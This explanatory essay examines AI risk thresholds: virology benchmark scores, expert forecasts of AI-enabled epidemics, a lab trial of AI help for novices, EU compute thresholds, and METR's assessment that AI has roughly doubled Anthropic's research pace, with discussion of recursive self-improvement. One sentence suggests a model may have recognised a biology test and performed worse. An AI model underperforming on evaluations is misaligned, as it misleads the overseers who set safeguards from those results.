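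Results from trials closer to the whole process have not consistently risen with VCT benchmark scores. In Anthropic's tests of how much a model helps people plan, participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it. With Claude Opus 4.5 the ratio was 1.97, just short of the twofold level that Anthropic had registered in advance as a warning. Anthropic then judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Over the same three models, VCT scores rose from about 35% to 38% and then 42%. The trials were small and had no published confidence intervals, so the dip may be noise. Opus 4.6 may also have recognised the test and performed worse as a result.

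### What experts expected

Someone still has to estimate how much a given VCT score changes the risk. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 study in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert's estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on the VCT.

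This is nearly a complete threshold claim. Most participants didn't expect AI to reach the level until after 2030. But the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that o3 had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

If the experts were right about the link between VCT scores and risk, the early crossing means the risk is now about five times their baseline. But those who expected the result in the 2030s may have been imagining AI that was much more capable in general, with a high VCT score as one sign of it. A model that reached the score without those other abilities would be less dangerous than the one they had in mind.

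A later survey, conducted after o3 had matched the virologists, suggests that experts did not raise their estimate fivefold in response. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people how likely a similar outbreak was in 2028. The median was again 0.3%, even though the question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The two surveys had different participants, so the comparison is rough, but the unchanged median is hard to reconcile with the view that the VCT result alone should raise the estimate to 1.5%.

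Ten years without such an epidemic would be little evidence for either estimate, because the chance of that happening is 97% at an annual risk of 0.3% and 86% at 1.5%. Even at the higher risk, we would have to wait about 200 years for a 95% chance of seeing one.

### The laboratory trial

A controlled experiment can at least test whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial so far. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, filters that block dangerous requests and could have hidden the models' effect.

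Participants worked in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They tried five tasks that stand in for building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was success at all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

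| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The trial found no benefit on its main outcome, but nine successes are too few to rule out a sizeable one. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62). Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

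Other results suggest AI helped somewhat. On 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, more people succeeded in the AI group than in the comparison group. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the registered result.

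The models' ability to answer expert questions was not enough to give beginners a virologist's skills. Experts write benchmark questions knowing the technical terms and what to ask, while a beginner may not recognise a wrong answer. In the DNA task, the models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, so more practised users might have got more help from the same models.

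Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues asked their 77 respondents to predict the two completion rates.

| | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The trial contradicts the forecast of 27%, because four or fewer successes among 77 people would be extremely unlikely if that were the true rate. It does not contradict the forecast that AI would roughly double the success rate, since the forecast ratio of 2.3 lies inside the trial's interval. The superforecasters came closest to the two completion rates and the virologists were furthest away, but the virologists came closest to the observed ratio between the rates. There were only 17 virologists, so their accuracy on the ratio may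 be luck.

Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a later trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without, the median would rise to 0.7%. This gives Parry and colleagues a second threshold claim, based on what people do in a laboratory instead of how a model answers questions. Respondents still had to judge how laboratory success would affect the risk of an outbreak.

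The trial can't show what late-2026 models can do, because VCT scores have risen since then, people have had more practice with AI, and newer systems have tools for designing experiments and checking sequences. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The trial also didn't test whether anyone could obtain materials, set up a laboratory or connect all the steps without help.

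If 5% of people succeeded without AI, a repeat of the same size would almost certainly detect a jump to 25% with AI, but it couldn't detect a small change. Respondents expected 7% of an AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat, and reliably distinguishing 7% from 5% would take about 2,200 people in each group.

### Training compute in law

Some laws use training compute, which regulators can check before a model is finished, as a warning sign. *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, which took effect in August 2025, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. A 2023 US executive order required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations,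 but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Heim and Koessler defend training compute thresholds as a first filter. More training compute has tended to produce more capable models, and a more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it. Developers can estimate compute before training, and outsiders such as cloud providers can verify it. Compute is expensive, so most small developers stay below the threshold. Heim and Koessler think a model that crosses the threshold should get a closer examination, and tests should then determine which safeguards it needs.

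In Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker asks whether risk really changes at a particular amount of compute. She considers the relationship too uncertain and too quick to change for a fixed number to work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sets out several reasons:

- developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute;
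- a model can perform better by using more compute when it answers, which a training threshold doesn't count;
- a smaller model can learn from a larger one's outputs and come close to its ability with much less training;
- fine-tuning can change what a model does for less than 1% of the original compute.

The errors can be large. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations could perform like one trained with up to 2 × 10²⁵, while its training compute stayed well below the EU threshold. Heim and Koessler also recommend counting only the main training run, because later training usually used about 1% as much compute. That advice is outdated now that developers use much more reinforcement learning. The EU law's explanatory text also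 counts later training.

False alarms will also become more common if the threshold stays fixed. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10²⁶. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fourfold a year, a rate that takes them from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ in about 20 months. Crossing a fixed threshold therefore mostly shows when a model was made and how much its developer could spend.

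Heim and Koessler agree with Hooker that compute is a crude proxy for risk and that some low-compute models could be dangerous. But they reply that Hooker misjudges the purpose of the thresholds, which is mainly to decide which models regulators should examine. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise argues that compute should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper by the AI developer Cohere, draws on Hooker's essay and recommends thresholds that change over time, additional criteria and clearer rules for counting operations.

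Heim and Koessler argue convincingly for using a compute threshold as an easy-to-apply first filter, provided regulators update it and have another way to catch dangerous models below it. Hooker is more convincing on whether 10²⁵ FLOP predicts danger, since nobody has shown that harm becomes more likely at that level, and there are too few cases of serious harm to test whether it does.

The EU threshold has been slow to change. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher one. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, supported a revision along with a way for developers to contest the classification. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. But in April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had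 not committed to doing so, although dozens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months.

### When to act without proof

Acting on an unvalidated threshold can still be rational if a miss would cost much more than a false alarm. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, L the expected loss if nobody acts, e the share of that loss that safeguards would prevent, and C their cost. Acting is worthwhile when

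p × e × L > C, or p > C / (e × L).

For example, the median expert in the 2025 survey put the annual risk of a major epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Two safeguards together would reduce the risk to 0.4%: protections against people tricking models into giving dangerous help, and a legal duty to screen customers and orders for synthetic DNA. If each epidemic killed 100,000 people, this reduction of 0.85 percentage points would prevent an average of 850 deaths a year. At $10 million per life, that is worth $8.5 billion a year.

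| Yearly cost of the safeguards | Probability of danger above which they are worthwhile |
|---|---|
| $100 million | 1.2% |
| $1 billion | 12% |
| $10 billion | never |

The last row shows that precaution doesn't justify every measure. A deadlier epidemic would lower all the required probabilities, and less effective safeguards would raise them. For example, one company's filters prevent little harm if people can get the same help from an unprotected model. The cost should also include useful work that the safeguards block, such as vaccine research, which may itself save lives.

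The time it takes to build safeguards can strengthen the case for acting early. AI Frontiers points out that companies can need months to decide which questions a model should refuse, collect examples and test the filters. If the next model might be dangerous and will be ready sooner than that, a company that waits for proof won't have its filters ready in time. Heim and Koessler accept precautionary measures based on compute alone if regulators can remove them once they prove unnecessary. Somebody has to keep collecting evidence to show whether the measures are needed, for example by repeating the laboratory trial with newer models.

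None of this shows that the threshold predicts anything. If the probability of danger is 5% both before and after a model reaches some score, the same safeguards are worthwhile at both times. The score may still be useful as an agreed point at which a company has to act, like the rules Grace suggests writing in advance, even though reaching it gives the company no new evidence of danger.

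## A full test case: has AI doubled the pace of AI research?

Anthropic has set an action threshold for the automation of its own research. Rodriguez's *AI is now building AI twice as fast* describes it as the point at which the company's AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely. In August 2026, it said its models had not reached that point. On 5 November, after 11 weeks with the company's internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mainly because of AI.

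This claim has a number, a starting date and a stated cause, which makes it easier to test than most. But outsiders can check only some of the benchmark scores, and Anthropic has withheld most of the evidence about the cause.

### Pace and cause

The threshold requires that models improve twice as fast and that AI's help with research causes the speedup. If Anthropic had found a much better training method, its models might have improved twice as fast without any help from AI. AI could also double what each researcher gets done without changing the pace, if further improvements had become harder to find.

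"Twice as fast" also needs a fixed baseline. On Epoch AI's public index, a pace of 25 points a year would be 2.3 times Anthropic's rate up to October 2024 (about 11 points a year) but 1.8 times its rate over the following 13 months (about 14 points a year). Anthropic would then have crossed its threshold using the first baseline but not the second.

METR uses more than one baseline. Its main judgement compares the current pace with that of March 2024 to October 2025, but a METR passage quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* compares the past year's progress with that of the two years from October 2023. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warns that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast.

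A moving baseline is worse still. If the pace rises by half every year and the company always compares it with the year before, the ratio is always 1.5 and never reaches 2, although after two years the pace is 2.25 times its starting level. Anterola and colleagues also base their threshold for automated research on the measured pace of progress, so a regulator who adopted it would need to fix the index and the dates of the comparison period in advance.

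### From February to November

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May, judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and considered the report's survey of Anthropic staff weak evidence.

After Anthropic proposed changes, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) did not object to how the company presented the available evidence. It still asked for a larger survey with better framing and finer answer options, and for indicators that would give earlier warning. It also pointed out that research could speed up substantially before AI automated all of it. A company that watches only for full automation could therefore miss that speedup.

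In August Anthropic said publicly that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". Rodriguez reports that METR later got 1.97 from the company's private numbers. That is less than 2, but no index of this kind is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.00. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

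Two more estimates came in system cards, the documents that Anthropic publishes with new models. The table puts them beside the others.

| Source of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, April, with the break at Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.86 |
| Anthropic's public risk report, August | below 2 |
| Anthropic's private numbers, as calculated by METR | 1.97 |
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, September | at least 1.5 |
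| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR's trend line, November | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's overall judgement, November | about 2 (perhaps 1.3 or 3) |

The figure for Opus 5.5 comes from *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, and the figure for Haiku 5.5 comes from Infobae. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.) The estimates share most of their models and probably most of their errors, so they don't amount to repeated confirmation.

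Soon after METR published its report, Anthropic declared in a filing for its stock-market launch that it had crossed its own threshold. According to Rodriguez, the company based this on the current pace and on what it expects from its next models, and has said only that it is evaluating the implications. An action threshold can reasonably rest on a forecast, since security measures take time to build. But because the declaration rests partly on a forecast, it is not an independent measurement that the pace has doubled.

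### What METR measured

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and the efficiency of training methods, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. It also interviewed about 15 key employees, thezvi reports.

Its main published result uses the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before. The data include three models that the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames and when their training runs ended: Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October.

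The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 describes the uncertainty of the fitted trend. If you treat it as a spread of probability around 1.9, the chance that the true ratio is at least 2 is roughly 40%. The trend is therefore good evidence that the pace rose, but not much evidence either way on whether it at least doubled.

METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 is a judgement by people who had also seen the unpublished evidence. They wrote that they "would not be surprised" by a true figure near either end, which is a looser statement than a 95% interval. They also disagreed among themselves and limited the claim to well-specified tasks, where the model has clear instructions.

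### Whether the steeper line holds up

Rodriguez says the line of scores suddenly got about twice as steep around October 2025. If somebody picked that month by looking at the chart, an interval that treats the date as fixed is too narrow, as in the search for a break in TasteVal.

In Anthropic's own figures from April 2026, the size of the speed-up depends heavily on the break date. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the pace rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. If the break is moved to Claude Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, the pace more than quadruples, from 15.7 to 67.4. The 67.4 figure depends almost entirely on one model, Claude Mythos Preview, which came out in April and scored far above the earlier trend.

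The April figures also allow a partial out-of-sample test. If Mythos Preview had been a lucky result or a single leap, the ratio would have fallen as later models were added. Opus 4.6 scored roughly 153, and Mythos Preview scored roughly 161 two months later. The old pace would have added between 2 and 3 points, so the leap added about 5 more. A year at the old pace plus one such leap comes to about 21 points, or 1.35 times the old pace. METR's figure of 1.9 is well above that, and it covers about half a year of later models. The comparison is rough because Anthropic may have changed the index since April, but it is evidence that a single leap of that size is not the whole explanation.

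Most of this support comes from models that outsiders can't test. The Haiku 5.5 estimate of 1.7 left out the newest internal models, and METR's figure is higher because it included them. As thezvi concedes, one could still argue from released models alone that Mythos brought a step up and that the rate had otherwise not changed. Without the internal models, the finding that progress sped up still holds, but the case against a single step is much weaker.

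METR also repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, with other sets of benchmarks and without certain models. Rodriguez reports that almost every version gave an estimate near two. Thomas, in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, writes that the estimate varied more between methods than the published interval of 1.5 to 2.8 suggests. Both can be right if most versions agree and a few are far off, but the published interval is then best treated as the minimum uncertainty.

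Including internal models can also create a dating error. Developers usually release a model some time after training ends. Suppose this delay is three months, and an analyst dates the older models by release but the newest by the end of training. A year of progress then appears to have taken nine months, so a constant pace looks 1.33 times as fast. METR had the training dates and could have avoided this error by using them for every model. Anyone repeating the analysis from public information would need to watch for it.

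Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when measured against other companies' models than against its own past. According to Rodriguez, METR says this may be because Anthropic was catching up or because its rivals tuned their models more closely to the tests.

Public ECI scores show roughly how much Anthropic caught up. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 150 in late November 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored about 155 in December. By 9 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the index at about 174. Anthropic had gained about 24 points, and the frontier had gained about 19. So around a fifth of Anthropic's gain came from closing the gap with OpenAI.

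On these figures, Anthropic's public pace was about 25 points a year, or 1.8 times its rate over the previous 13 months. The whole frontier rose by about 21 points a year, 1.4 times its earlier pace. The frontier figure depends heavily on the last models in the series, because up to September the frontier was rising at about its old rate of 15 points a year. Each figure compares only a first and a last score, so a point or two of error matters. The figures support a faster pace at Anthropic, but they don't show that the whole industry has doubled its pace.

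The economist Karthik Tadepalli also checked METR's finding against public data. Rodriguez says he expected to cast doubt on it and came away convinced.

### What people expected

Nobody seems to have named October 2025 in advance. The scenario *AI 2027* included a comparable speed-up but dated it to early 2027. That prediction, though a few months late, is much better than a pattern found afterwards.

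Several people who study the question had expected less. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for this year, according to thezvi. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much.

METR started from a similar position. It considered a marked acceleration unlikely because returns diminish and progress depends on growth in computing power, so an acceleration would have required remarkable growth in other inputs. This reasoning appears in *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's report.

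These expectations make it less likely that METR found a doubling because it was looking for one, but they also give a sceptic reason to ask for strong evidence. A true ratio of 1.2, near the middle of Greenblatt's range, lies well outside the interval for the AECI trend, so random error in the scores is a poor explanation. A sceptic would have a stronger case arguing that something other than general progress made the trend steeper, such as catching up or a single unusually large training run. Greenblatt did not argue this and now says he was seriously wrong.

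### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR attributes about 80% of today's acceleration to AI and calls this number very uncertain. On the simplest reading, if the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old pace. AI then multiplies the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7.

If Anthropic's threshold requires AI's help by itself to double the pace, the total speed-up would have to reach about 2.7 before the company crossed it. If the threshold requires only a doubled pace with AI as the main cause, METR's central estimate already meets it. Rodriguez's description of the threshold fits the stricter reading a little better, but Anthropic evidently does not read it that way.

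METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. Anthropic uses more computing power every year, but it did so before October 2025 too, and steady growth can't explain why the line became steeper. Other explanations, such as a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough, might have started the acceleration, but in Rodriguez's account they can't explain why it has lasted.

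The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, as Naam reports in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. This differs somewhat from METR's conclusion but doesn't directly contradict it, because METR's statement concerns compute for training, while money also pays for researchers, data, experiments and AI agents. An economist who counts spending on agents as an input and an evaluator who counts the agents' work as AI's contribution may be describing the same thing. Imas and Garicano leave open how much of the gain came from AI.

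The timing fits poorly with METR's account. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, just when the line steepened, and that AI's share has grown since. Unless the other causes faded as AI's help increased, the pace should have kept rising throughout the year. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have risen further, but a single straight line fitted from October 2025 onward would not show such a rise.

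In informal Slack polls, employees using the company's best internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, with Claude Mythos 5, the average estimate was half that. METR considers these estimates very weak evidence because employees put little effort into them and because individual output is not the same as the company's overall progress.

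A twelvefold gain on some of the work is compatible with a doubling overall. Suppose AI makes a share s of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. The whole job then becomes

1 / (1 − s + s/12)

times as fast, which equals 2 when s is about 55%. The remaining 45%, such as waiting for experiments to finish, limits the total. Even if that share of the work became instantaneous, the overall gain would be only about 2.2.

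Code volume has the same problem. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) put this figure into several standard economic models and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues at METR disagreed with his conclusion. Even if he is right, doubling researchers' output doesn't double progress unless experiments and computing power keep up.

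Controlled trials could measure AI's effect more directly, but they have become difficult to run. METR's trial in early 2025 found that developers took 19% longer with AI tools, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. In a second trial, METR (2026) cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part. It also could not reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once. METR believes AI speeds developers up more now than it did in early 2025, but calls its new data only very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

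Anthropic could run a better trial by giving a new internal model to some of its teams, chosen at random, a few weeks before the others, then comparing how much each team's work improved the next training run. This would measure the extra help from the newest model but not the total effect of AI, and teams sharing results would make the comparison less accurate.

### Evidence that outsiders can't see

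METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and a table showing which kinds of evidence it had to leave out. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but he cites commercial sensitivity and argues that explaining what drives the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap", increasing the risks METR is worried about. This is a serious argument for withholding training methods, but a weaker one for withholding the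 dates and overall scores of models, since a competitor could learn little from them about how to build the models.

METR's independence adds some weight to its judgement. KSL reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies for its work, though they give it access and free use of their models. Its conclusion is also less convenient for Anthropic than the company's August report was. But an honest evaluator can still misread ambiguous evidence, and METR says that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations.

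McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stands against its safety policy. To be useful as a test, that analysis should state the baseline period, the version of the index, the rule for dating models and how Anthropic chose the break. It could also include a forecast. METR saw Anthropic's internal predictions of a future model's results. If the company published such predictions before releasing the model, outsiders could score them without learning how it trained the model.

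### Minutes of real research work

Naam objects that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do for research. He uses internal figures from two other companies, Google and OpenAI. Models succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks that take people about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. The 16-minute figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and faulty tools.

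The usual conversion from ECI scores to time horizons gives nearly nine hours instead of 16 minutes for OpenAI (33 times as long), and about six hours instead of nine minutes for Google (41 times as long). Part of the gap arises because METR didn't time specialists, who can be up to ten times as fast. Correcting for the full factor of ten still leaves a three- or fourfold gap.

A gap between benchmark results and real work does not by itself contradict a doubled pace. If real work always lagged benchmarks by a factor of 33, both would grow equally fast, and at METR's 131-day doubling time real work would be about 22 months behind. Naam's stronger evidence is that the gap widened at OpenAI, which counts against assuming that faster benchmark gains bring equally fast gains in real research. But this evidence concerns a different company, and researchers may have given better models harder tasks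 of the same length, which would hold down the measured success rate.

AI help with short tasks can also speed up research a great deal. METR heard that AI so far helps mainly as an assistant and does little fully autonomous work. One Anthropic researcher described colleagues finding promising directions because they can "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". If each idea has a 10% chance of working, trying ten instead of one raises the chance of at least one success from 10% to 65%. This works even if the model is unreliable, as long as people can easily recognise a good result.

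METR partly accepts the objection, saying it may have overestimated the acceleration because the AECI focuses on easily checked tasks. It says it may also have underestimated the acceleration, because the index has sometimes risen more slowly than AI's effects in the world. For example, AI progress on maths tests has not sped up much, even though models have begun to solve famous open problems. Naam's data are a good reason not to extend METR's finding to all research work, but they do little to weaken its narrower claim about well-specified tasks.

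### A jump or a loop

The philosopher Toby Ord reads the scores differently. Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and large runs usually bring a one-off gain. After allowing for that gain, Ord finds that the remaining line is only about 1.4 times as steep as before. This happens to match the rough figure for the whole frontier, but Ord removes a jump from Anthropic's scores, whereas the frontier figure adds other companies' models.

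Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, not on the test scores, which are the part it left unredacted. He may be right, but readers can't check. METR's compute data are directly relevant to Ord's point because they should show whether the Mythos run departed from earlier growth.

The alternative that worries people most is a feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up research and faster research produces still better AI sooner. Rodriguez describes a case in which two years of progress take one year, then six months, then three months.

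A loop doesn't have to accelerate like that. Suppose a new model doubles the amount of research that Anthropic can do, but the next improvement takes twice as much research to find. The pace then stays the same, even though AI is contributing more. A straight line therefore doesn't rule out a loop, and an upward bend could have other causes.

The next two years of scores could still distinguish between the main possibilities. The table starts in October 2026 and uses the old pace of 15.5 points a year from Anthropic's April figures. The last row shows an invented loop whose pace doubles every year.

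| What happens after October 2026 | Gain after 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to the old pace | 8 | 16 | 31 |
| 1.4 times the old pace | 11 | 22 | 43 |
| 1.9 times the old pace | 15 | 29 | 59 |
| 1.9 times at first, doubling every year | 18 | 42 | 127 |

If AECI scores scatter about as much as Epoch AI's, where new records fall up to 4 points from the trend line, a single model's score could reveal a return to the old pace within about six months. Telling 1.4 from 1.9 would take about twice as long. A runaway loop and a steady 1.9 would be only 3 points apart after six months but 13 apart after a year, so in spring 2027 it would probably be too early to tell whether a loop was under way, whatever the scores.

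METR saw no sign that a shortage of computing power, data or ideas would stop progress within 12 months. It is not confident of this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of these bottlenecks.

Scores alone can't show that AI causes a continuing acceleration. Better evidence would be the gains Anthropic gets from the same amount of training compute with each successive model, along with a record of how much of the research AI did. If those gains grew after each new internal model reached the staff, and grew less on teams that received it late, a feedback loop would be the best explanation. If they grew only when Anthropic began a larger training run, Ord's reading would explain them best.
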